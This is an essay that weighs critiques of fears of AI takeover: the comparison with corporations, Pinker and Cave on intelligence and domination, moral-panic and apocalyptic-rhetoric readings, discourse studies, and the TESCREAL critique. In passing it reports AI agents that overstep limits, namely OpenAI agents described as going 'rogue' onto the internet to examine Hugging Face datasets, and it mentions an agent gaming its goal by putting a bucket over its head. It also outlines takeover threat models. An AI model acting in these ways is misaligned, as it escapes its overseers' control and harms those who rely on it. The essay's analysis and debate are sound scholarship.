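The best case for calm is that we have survived companies, which have done terrible things but which governments have taxed, broken up and forbidden to employ children. A person who thinks AI resembles companies may reasonably expect to manage it in the same way. However, companies depend on people. A strawberry company that planned to destroy civilisation would need pickers, lawyers and customers, any of whom could refuse. Shalizi himself notes in *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, that markets and states "actually run on human beings". In the comments on Language Log's *A dangerous degree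 of accidental intelligence*, a commenter called Seth concluded that every market and bureaucracy would cease to exist if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would carry on. Another commenter answered that Farrell and Shalizi mean to deny precisely this independence, but a metaphor can't settle whether machines could run without us.

The word "slow" also matters, because legislators had decades to learn what cars do to cities. The protection that human staff provide may be shrinking, since Stross says that companies now keep a person only as long as that person does the job more efficiently than software.

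If Chiang is right about companies, people who fear AI have another reason to worry, because companies are building it. An organisation that can't judge whether its course of action is a good idea is poorly suited to building a machine that may have the same defect. Chiang would want governments to regulate the companies, and many of the people whose fears he was explaining would now agree.

### Why would it want to dominate?

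In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In his view, despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped human brains, and computers have no such history. He finds it telling that so few people predicting AI's future imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

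Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't entail a lust for power, but Bostrom can't be assuming that it does, because his orthogonality thesis makes the same point as Pinker. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker has debated the subject for years without addressing instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek power only as a means to its other goals.

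Unlike an alpha male, the strawberry picker doesn't need status, mates or followers, so it could pursue its goal on an empty planet. People have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms, and testosterone had very little to do with it. Pinker's diagnosis fits the robot dictators in films much better. It might also fit some of the men who worry about AI. If it does, surveys should find that men worry more than women.

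*Lemoine Syndrome*, a short post on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's blog, traces the fear of AI to projection of our own "selfish-genes". The post says AI doesn't want or fear anything and merely follows its users' orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok". But the takeover argument already describes an algorithm that runs amok while following orders.

Pinker has a second argument, which doesn't depend on projection. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system that makes paperclips while ignoring every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and put it in charge. Calling the system stupid is hard to reconcile with his own view that goals are separate from intelligence. The rest of his argument is a prediction that engineers will build in safeguards with the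 common sense that went into table saws. He expected them to have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", but he wrote that in 2015, and progress since then has not been slow. His confidence in common sense is more defensible, though the designers of the agent that put a bucket over its head presumably had common sense too, and it didn't prevent that behavior.

### Intelligence as a title to rule

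People who warn about AI usually assume that a much more intelligent machine would be a much more powerful one. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) argues that this assumption has an ugly history. He describes how people have used mental ability to justify power since Aristotle, who held that a man without reason is a slave by nature and better off under a master. European colonisers said the same about whole peoples. In 1923 the American psychologist Carl Brigham ranked races by the results of army intelligence tests. He went on to create the first SAT, the American college-entrance test, and later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless.

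Cave argues that a culture that equates intelligence with dominance will be inclined to fear a superintelligence. The subtitle of Cave's earlier essay *Intelligence* ends with "No wonder we fear super-smart robots". The idea is appealing because a man who believes he deserves his position because he is clever has a special reason to dread something cleverer.

Colonial history supports the fear of superintelligence at least as well as it explains it. Cave notes that for the colonial powers, superior technology was both the means of conquest and part of its justification. The justification was worthless, but the technology did make conquest possible, and warnings about AI rely only on that second point.

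The colonisers, however, weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had ships and guns, which suggests that power depends on much besides intelligence. In a 2014 newspaper article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and others wrote that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that for most of the last two thousand years, people would have given as much credit to virtues such as piety or hard work. Even Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", thought that ability achieved little without zeal and hard work. If that is right, warnings about superintelligence may overrate what a machine could do just by thinking. This is a good objection, and it doesn't depend on whether intelligence tests have been misused. Cave himself says that the ideological use of the concept of intelligence doesn't discredit the whole science of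 measuring it.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal extended the argument to race in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). Using examples from humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images, and film and television, they show that people usually picture AI as white in colour, ethnicity or both. One explanation is that the designers are mostly White. Cave and Dihal add that White people tend to associate intelligence and power with other White people, so they imagine a powerful machine as White too. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Dihal applied this to stories of AI takeover, saying that "White culture can't imagine being taken over" by superior beings who look like the races it has called inferior.

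Her remark is hard to reconcile with her earlier reading of robot stories as slave revolts. If White audiences were remembering the people their ancestors enslaved, one would expect at least some of the frightening robots to look like those people. Perhaps some stories express the fear of a servant's revenge and others the fear of a superior.

Other scholars have argued about how AI is portrayed. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asks for more attention to gender and to the different forms that whiteness takes in AI. Cave and Dihal reply in *Race and AI* that variety isn't the same as diversity, because White-looking machines get a broad range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) is openly hostile, and objects that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. That doesn't answer a paper about how people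 portray AI, but it would be a fair reply to anyone who used the paper against the takeover argument, since the strawberry picker has no face and its colour wouldn't affect how dangerous it is.

### Alarm as a moral panic

Chiang remarked in passing that making AI friendly is more fun to think about than regulating an industry. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix have turned that thought into a theory in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), which describes the alarm about AI as a *moral panic*. In the standard pattern, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen set out in 1972, the press exaggerates a small incident, public figures condemn a group of people as a threat to society's values, experts offer remedies, and the authorities bring in controls that outlast the scare. The group, usually a marginal one, takes the blame for problems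 it didn't cause.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic over AI reverses the usual pattern, because the heads of the companies that make AI raise the alarm and the villain is an imaginary machine rather than a despised minority.

The theory depends on *reification*, treating social relations as if they were properties of a thing. The word "AI" covers methods, programs, data centres and systems that nobody has built yet. When people talk about all of these as a single agent with its own tendencies, they overlook the human decisions behind them. Luccioni and LaCroix list the conflicts that the industry has caused over electricity, water, working conditions, copyright and surveillance. These are disputes between groups of people with different interests. If people blame "AI" for them, however, the remedy appears to be a better-behaved AI, and a political dispute becomes a technical problem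 for engineers to solve through better design and safety procedures. Decisions that voters might have made then pass to experts, many of whom work for AI companies.

Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of an incident in July 2026, when agents developed by OpenAI went onto the internet to examine datasets hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They say that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the software, when ordinary law on product safety and corporate responsibility could have dealt with the failure.

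They are right that using the word "AI" loosely can help a company avoid responsibility. They also quote protest posters that mix killer robots with figures on the water that chatbots use, which supports their complaint that people often don't know which technology they are objecting to. But the takeover argument doesn't depend on the vague word, because it applies to systems that plan and act in pursuit of a goal, not to a program that reads medical scans.

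Calling the alarm a moral panic also assumes what critics of the warnings need to prove. A panic is by definition out of proportion to the harm, so critics have to estimate the harm before using the term. Luccioni and LaCroix call the feared machine fictional and say that superintelligence may never arrive, but they don't examine the reasons for expecting it to be dangerous. The alarm's resemblance to earlier panics doesn't show that it is disproportionate, since a justified alarm could also involve excited newspapers, worried experts and new laws.

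Luccioni and LaCroix also say that debates about extinction push aside questions about resources and ownership, but the evidence in their own introduction suggests otherwise. They report that most Americans oppose the expansion of data centres, that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted construction, and that this opposition became one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 midterm elections. This happened while the extinction warnings were at their loudest. The opposition might have been stronger without the warnings, but Luccioni and LaCroix offer no comparison that would show it.

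Not everyone who warns about AI treats the danger as a technical problem. That criticism fits people who expect alignment research to take care of everything, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who make the plainly political demand that the industry's most ambitious product be banned. The Hugging Face incident leaves room for both political and technical responses, since a court can hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did while engineers try to find out why they did it.

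## How does the language of extinction persuade?

Scholars of rhetoric study how warnings about AI persuade people. They work from the public text, so they don't have to diagnose the speakers. They usually object that the warnings persuade people for a bad reason, by following the pattern of religious prophecies about the end of the world, which Western audiences have heard for two thousand years.

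### Apocalypse with and without a heaven

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) listed the features that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses share and looked for each one in popular books about AI. In these apocalypses, believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in it. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) add a universe divided in two, which AI writing presents as a conflict between mind and body and between machines and biology.

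Geraci found all this in the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both regret that biological brains learn slowly and then die. They expect people to upload their minds into machines and join far more intelligent AIs in a heaven-like civilisation that spreads across the universe, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire".

But Moravec and Kurzweil are looking forward to this. People who warn of a takeover aren't offering anyone a new body. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to keep the present world going, and in their scenario nobody is left to enjoy what the machines build. Some people who warn about AI also hope for paradise, as Sam Altman does, but a person can accept the takeover argument without sharing that hope.

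In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) introduces the warnings through a longer pattern with six stages. The table shows Thelot's AI version of that pattern beside Yudkowsky and Soares's warning.

| Stage | AI version, according to Thelot | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Not needed |
| Prophecy | AI will free us from our mortal bodies | If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies |
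| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is upended | Not needed |
| Existential risk | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | The same |
| Intervention | A technologist solves the alignment problem | Governments stop anyone from building it |
| Utopia | Abundance, life on other planets, digital immortality | Not promised |

Thelot's version takes its prophecy and its utopia from optimists like Kurzweil and its existential risk from people like Yudkowsky. The two groups expect very different things to happen. Without the optimists' contribution, only a warning, a danger and a remedy remain, and almost any warning about something serious seems to have those.

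Apocalypses also separate the saved from the damned. Thelot asks who will get into the digital heaven, and suspects it will be those who can afford the technology. Geraci and Robinson credit Syed Mustafa Ali with the related objection that Geraci's own work leaves out the history of race and colonialism. These are fair questions to put to Kurzweil, but they apply less to a scenario in which everyone dies, including rich technologists.

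Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings should matter less to policymakers than to anyone studying our "repressed ancient anxieties". Yet one of Thelot's examples of a secular intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An astronomer who found an asteroid on course for the earth would also have to issue a prophecy, describe a threat to human survival and call for somebody to intervene. By Thelot's reasoning, a government could dismiss that warning as an expression of ancient anxieties.

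### Evil, time and authority

The rhetorician O'Leary (1994), in *Arguing the Apocalypse*, treats people who believe in the end of the world as an audience that speakers have persuaded, and studies what those speakers say about evil, time and authority. They explain why the world is so bad and who is to blame (*evil*), say how near the end is (*time*), and give the audience a reason to believe the message (*authority*). Berger, in *Ends and Means*, a review of several books on apocalypse, explains that speakers combine the first two themes by promising that time will end, and evil with it, which makes sense of evil.

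This method gives quite different results for two documents from the spring of 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter, published in March, the signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and called for an immediate six-month pause. The letter therefore presents AI as a rival to humanity and implies that there is very little time to act.

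The Statement on AI Risk, published in May, gives no date and blames nobody. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but offers no argument, so nearly all of the sentence's force comes from the authority of its signatories. A reader who recognised none of the names would learn only that some people hold this opinion.

The theme of evil fits AI warnings worst. *Apocalyptic argumentation* applies O'Leary's themes to Donald Trump and ISIS, and reports that Trump's supporters and the jihadists both see themselves as fighting for God against evil forces. The takeover argument has no such enemy, because the grain-counting machine is dangerous but not wicked. A campaigner could cast the AI companies as the villains, but the heads of three of them signed the Statement.

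O'Leary also distinguishes tragic from comic versions of the end. According to *The Long View*, a review of his book, in tragedy good and evil characters head toward an inevitable catastrophe, while in comedy foolish or mistaken people learn better and stumble into a happy ending. Berger recounts O'Leary's example of the Millerites, an American movement of the 1830s and 1840s that expected Christ's return. Many members had campaigned against slavery or alcohol and came to think that society's evils were too deep to reform.

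By this standard most takeover warnings are comic, because they treat the catastrophe as avoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares put an "if" in their title, and they lobby governments, which would be pointless if the end were fixed. A person who says that AI will inevitably destroy us is closer to the Millerites, and listeners might ask what they are supposed to do about it.

### A true warning would sound much the same

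Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, thinks the parallels with religion "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines". He points out that no apocalyptic vision has come true, and Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. But nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The failures do count against particular methods, such as calculating the date from scripture.

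Geraci recognises that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolate from measured progress in computing, which he considers more promising than reporting a vision. But he objects that exponential growth can't last, that resources run out, and that robot navigation and suggested email replies are a long way from godlike machines. These are good objections, and he could have made them without mentioning religion. He was writing in about 2018, when Kurzweil's team at Google was working on the email replies. Machines have advanced a lot since then, though nobody has uploaded a mind.

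Warnings that turned out to be right have used the same language. In *If Jeremiah Is Going to Stay, He Needs to Change His Tone*, Kondenar calls Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) a jeremiad, after the prophet Jeremiah, and traces the apocalyptic tone of later environmental writing to it. Carson opened the book with a town where the birds had stopped singing. She was right that pesticides were killing birds, and ten years later the United States banned most uses of DDT.

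A false prediction can also concern a real danger. In a 1997 article, O'Leary analysed a forecast that an earthquake would strike New Madrid, Missouri, in December 1990. The forecast caused widespread panic in the Midwest, and he found patterns of reasoning in the debate that are typical of religious apocalypse. No earthquake came, but New Madrid does lie in a dangerous seismic zone, where several huge earthquakes struck in 1811 and 1812. People were right to ignore the date, but not to conclude that the town was safe. Judging the danger required seismological evidence, which rhetorical analysis couldn't provide.

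One student of philosophy and religion, who finds the religious parallel damaging, has tried to remove the religious element from the warning while keeping the danger. On this view, the religious element is the single event in which one machine suddenly seizes or saves the world. Without it, there are still many automated systems that trade shares and manage workers for profit, and they may gradually take decisions out of human hands. That danger is worth worrying about, but it is different from the original one. The suddenness of a predicted event is also a poor reason to think the prediction false, since earthquakes and nuclear wars are sudden too.

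The same student makes a better argument by comparing track records, which help a listener judge whether forecasters are reliable. Climate scientists have earned trust. In a review of 17 older climate models, all had correctly projected warming, and ten had got the rate about right. AI researchers, by contrast, spent decades promising more than they could deliver. In recent years, however, forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. And nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, however well they have predicted what AI can do.

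### Is it true, sincere and right?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a way of judging public speech by more than its form. He argued that a person who honestly tries to convince others claims that the statement is *true*, that the speaker is *sincere*, and that the statement is *right* by norms the speaker and listeners can accept. Listeners may challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. A speaker who instead relies on rank, bargaining or a hidden agenda is acting *strategically*, trying to get a result without winning agreement by argument.

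In 2024 a group of critics applied these tests to the warnings of AI extinction and concluded that the warnings fail all three. On truth, they argue that the idea of a superintelligent machine is confused. In their view, intelligence belongs to living people with bodies and a shared social life, and describing the matter in a brain can't explain it any more than describing atoms could explain the 2008 financial crisis. They may be right about human minds, but the takeover argument requires only a machine that is very good at finding means to an end, and chess programs can find winning moves without taking part in social life.

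The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is a separate claim that can also be true or false. The signatories place AI "alongside" these dangers, which is a claim about how much attention it deserves. They don't say that the three are equally likely, or that a pandemic would kill everyone. But most readers already take pandemics and nuclear war seriously, and may extend the same belief to AI without noticing that the evidence is much weaker. There have been many pandemics, and nuclear weapons destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no AI has ever taken control of a country. In defence of the comparison, governments work to prevent a full-scale nuclear war even though there has never been one.

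The critics question whether the warnings are sincere. They point to Altman, who warns about AI while his company tries to build it, and to Elon Musk, who signed the March letter while investing in an AI company of his own. They concede that they can't know anyone's motives and that some people who give the warnings probably believe them. Even if Altman were insincere, we couldn't conclude anything from that about the other signatories.

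Habermas's worry about rank is more damaging, at least to one use of the Statement. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that some people might think such warnings belonged to science fiction. He answered them by quoting the Statement and calling it an "expert consensus". Its hundreds of signatures show that many experts agree, but not that most do, because nobody collected signatures from those who didn't. Dowden also gave his audience no reason to believe the Statement. The takeover argument supplies reasons, so the Statement can introduce a discussion of them, but Dowden was using it to settle the matter.

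On rightness, the critics object that the warnings depend on *longtermism*, the view that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future, and that they impose Western ideas of individual freedom on the rest of the world. But people can object to being killed along with their families without accepting either idea. The critics have a stronger case about the word "priority", because giving priority to one problem usually leaves less for others, and the Statement's signatories didn't say which problems should get less. Shortly before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, 122 civil-society organisations wrote to the prime minister to complain that industry dominated the debate while the problems of the people these organisations represented went unheard. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is real could also have signed that letter.

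### Eighty-one papers and a million tweets

Critics may choose to analyse a speech or book because it fits their theory. Discourse analysts try to avoid this by collecting texts according to a rule and asking the same questions of each.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and used a coding sheet to record how it defines AI, how it handles time and probability, and whether it discusses the money, hardware and institutions that a dangerous AI would depend on.

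Many of the papers present AI as humanity's competitor, and many link the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient. Estimates of dates and probabilities are very common. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for instance, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make a guess look objective and its author look like an expert. They also found almost no discussion of chips, investment or politics in the papers.

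The takeover argument doesn't require a conscious machine, so papers that rely on one have weakened their own case. Anyone who predicts explosive growth in AI should also explain where the chips and electricity will come from. But Bareis and colleagues don't count how many papers make each mistake, so "many" might mean thirty or sixty. Their sample also leaves out the books and blog posts in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the argument. Rough probabilities are better than words like "looming" for showing readers when two forecasters disagree.

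Bareis and colleagues also claim that the story of catastrophic AI is "creating political lock-in effects", meaning that it commits governments to one view of the problem. Academic papers couldn't establish this, and the evidence Bareis and colleagues give is a list of examples in their introduction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Statement's warning to the European Parliament in 2023. A year later the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for some advanced models.

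These examples show that the warnings reached people in power. But California's governor vetoed the bill, which would be unlikely if the state were locked in. Bareis and colleagues also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, although he wants faster AI development and has publicly mocked the warnings. To demonstrate lock-in, they would have to trace a decision to the warnings and show that later governments found it hard to reverse.

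Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied public language on a much larger scale, using 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to 2024 and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. Software represented each word as a point in a mathematical space, with words used in similar contexts close together. It then grouped the words into topics, which the researchers labelled. In the Twitter topic they called "Existential Risk", the nearest words were *take over*, *destroy*, *utopia*, *singularity* and *wipe out*.

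So people on Twitter do talk about paradise and destruction in similar contexts, as Thelot's pattern would suggest, even though the takeover argument promises no paradise. (This doesn't mean that the same people believe in both. An enthusiast and a pessimist who argued about the singularity would produce the same result.)

The researchers also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and one of the researchers coded the transcripts. They identified three recurring debates: whether engineers should build AI from rules or let it learn from data, whether AI is a tool or something like a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. People who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either the benefits or the dangers, and seldom both. The language of catastrophe had the opposite of its intended effect on at least one interviewee, whom the researchers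 call Sergio. He said that when he hears "catastrophic" or any other big word, "I switch off completely". The researchers recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn, so we can't infer how often the public reacts this way.

Anthis and colleagues suspect that a warning can also persuade people of the wrong part of its message. When a campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly, listeners may remember only the first claim, which is exciting news for an investor. The researchers' main example is Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The researchers didn't measure whether warnings have this effect, and one founder's remark is weak evidence for a general rule. But if Altman's account is accurate, Yudkowsky helped convince him to take superintelligence seriously without convincing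 him not to build it.

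## Did one movement's beliefs produce the fear?

If Yudkowsky did help bring OpenAI into being, a few enthusiasts may have shaped both the AI industry and the fear of what it might build. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, hold a similar view. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that seven related futurist movements, whose names form the acronym TESCREAL, drive the race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task. They regard the hope of an AI paradise and the fear of an AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin".

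### Seven movements

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports about funding, and histories of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, which is named *The TESCREAL Bundle* after their paper. The table follows Globaia's digest of the paper.

| Movement | Beginnings | Central idea | Some leading figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, Max More, Nick Bostrom |
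| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, helped by free markets | More, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 (the word) | Self-improving AI will transform history | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Our descendants will spread to the stars and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
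| Effective altruism | 2011 | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | The far future should weigh heavily in what we do now | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord |

The links between people are easy to document. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. A separate history, Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, also records this. Bostrom then co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, years before he started LessWrong.

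Money connects the movements to the AI companies. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou recounts that the investor Peter Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's institute. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel put $2.25 million into their company, DeepMind, and became its first major investor. Legg had first taken superintelligence seriously after hearing a talk by Yudkowsky.

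The movements' ideas and friendships helped start at least one leading AI company. It is harder to show that they drive the race to AGI now, when investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the TESCREAL bundle "no less integral". Gebru and Torres could test this by studying companies whose founders had no contact with these movements, including some in China. If those companies pursue AGI just as hard, profit and competition may be enough to explain the race.

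### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres trace the seven movements back to eugenics. The first eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the 1990s, new genetic technology made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the people who welcomed this a second wave of eugenics. They argue that transhumanism belongs to this second wave and that the other six movements are closely tied to transhumanism. On this account, people who try to build a mind superior to ours are continuing the eugenicists' project with different methods.

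Some of the evidence is embarrassing for the movements. Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for an email he had written in the 1990s. Oxford University investigated and said that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere, according to a finding he added to the apology (Bostrom, 2023). His 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people are having more children than clever ones.

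The Centre for Effective Altruism also tested PELTIV, a system for scoring people by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that candidates could earn points only for an IQ above 120 and lost points for an IQ of 100. People who worked on AI scored highest, while those working on poverty or climate change scored low.

This is good evidence that some influential members admired high IQs far too much. To show that the pursuit of AGI is itself eugenic, critics would also have to show that an attitude passed from one movement to the next and still motivates the people building AI. A shared origin isn't enough to show that. Galton also invented correlation, and the eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, but researchers who use their methods needn't share their aims. The takeover argument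 is even further from eugenics, because it compares people with machines and doesn't rank people.

Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with well-defined uses, and their reason doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built to read X-rays because they know what it is supposed to do, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. A developer could reply that testers can still check a general system for particular dangers, though the testers could never be sure they had thought of them all.

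### The same hopes, opposite conclusions

Many people who hold the movements' beliefs aren't afraid of AI, which we wouldn't expect if those beliefs caused the fear. Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Marc Andreessen, who thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths of sick children. Torres replies that their whole debate takes place within the TESCREAL worldview.

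Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions. Both think human minds aren't special, the future will soon become very strange, and our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. The comparison is a good one, and it shows the limits of Torres's reply. Like a belief in elections, a belief in superintelligence is shared by people on opposing sides, so it doesn't explain why anyone dreads superintelligence.

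In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and said that if it came down to us or the machines, he was with the machines. He later decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default. He belonged to the same movement before and after, but he changed his mind about whether the machine would share human values. His early hopes probably explain why he was thinking about superintelligence at all, but someone who longs for superintelligence has no obvious motive to invent reasons for banning it.

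The fear is also older than the movement. Turing's prediction came decades before it, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning of "the dominance of the machine" in 1960. The movement may still have done more than anyone else to develop and spread the fear.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on race and AI safety, builds on Gebru and Torres and argues that the threat of apocalypse makes members of the movements want to build AGI first. That may well be true of some company founders, but it isn't true of Yudkowsky and Soares.

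Torres wrote in a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, that Bostrom and his followers count anything that stops humanity from fulfilling its "potential" as an existential risk, and that they imagine this potential as trillions of happy digital people living in computers across the universe. A reader who doesn't want that future has no reason to mourn its loss, and might not realize that a warning about existential risk is partly about losing it. But Torres adds that everyone should care about existential risk in the plain sense of human extinction. The takeover argument relies only on that sense of the term.

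Torres once found that argument somewhat convincing but now rejects it, mainly because nobody has given a plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. Bostrom has suggested swarms of mosquito-like robots, and Yudkowsky has suggested airborne artificial bacteria. Defenders reply that a superintelligence would have technology we can't imagine. Torres answers that once magic is allowed, anything could happen, including our survival. Defenders can also say that a beginner knows he will lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. The analogy works only if the machine would outmatch us in the whole contest as much as the grandmaster outmatches the beginner at chess, which is part of what defenders are trying to prove.

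Torres also suspects defenders of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. By that reasoning, we should never sneeze if someone says a sneeze might blow up the universe. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI mostly expect it to arrive within decades and think the danger substantial. Yudkowsky, for instance, puts the chance of doom at 99.5 percent. He may be badly wrong, but the probability he gives isn't tiny. These objections, which have nothing to do with Julian Huxley, are the ones that bear on whether AI is dangerous.

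### A conspiracy theory?

James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and the researcher Eli Sennesh have called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory. They argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres leave out to present the philosophies as a toxic bundle promoted by Silicon Valley elites. Hughes and Sennesh returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they asked what a left-wing futurism might look like.

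The label "conspiracy theory" seems too strong, because a conspiracy is secret and Gebru and Torres mostly cite published books, public donations and organisations that list their founders. But their theory shares a fault with many conspiracy theories, in that hardly anything counts against it. People who build AGI count as evidence for the theory, and so do people who want to stop AGI. Gebru and Torres add that many people working on AGI may not realise how close they are to TESCREAL ideas.

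The categories are also loosely defined. Globaia describes Extropianism as a libertarian belief in boundless expansion, while Brennan describes it as the belief that we should settle space and create new kinds of minds. In *Red Lines*, Diana Wallens (2026) says Extropians think cloning is the best way to improve humanity. If critics can't agree on what a movement believes, they will have trouble showing that its beliefs caused the fear.

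Others have used the same kind of argument against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric to early twentieth-century disputes among Christians about the millennium. Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation, and Brennan similarly concludes that Torres's whole critique comes from a rejection of progress. Even if it does, Torres could be right that nobody has explained how an AGI would kill us. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so Torres and Yudkowsky hold similar positions on the most urgent policy question.

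### How a close community learns and errs

The movement's habits may explain more of the fear than its doctrines do. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people who worry about AI recruit each other and decide what to believe. They call these people an *epistemic community*, meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

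They illustrate recruitment with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, and decides to work on the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that influenced her biggest decisions is also shaping how governments and journalists think about AI.

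Money has helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects through his Future Fund, which dissolved after his company, FTX, went bankrupt. The community survived the loss, and Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 and received $110–130 million in philanthropic funding in 2024. That is far less than companies spend on building AI, but it is a lot for a new field of research, and a few donors can decide which questions people get paid to study.

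*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues also found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Such a community can learn quickly. Its members can skip the basics, get comments on a draft within hours, and work on problems that a university department might consider silly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field avoided academia's drawbacks this way but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

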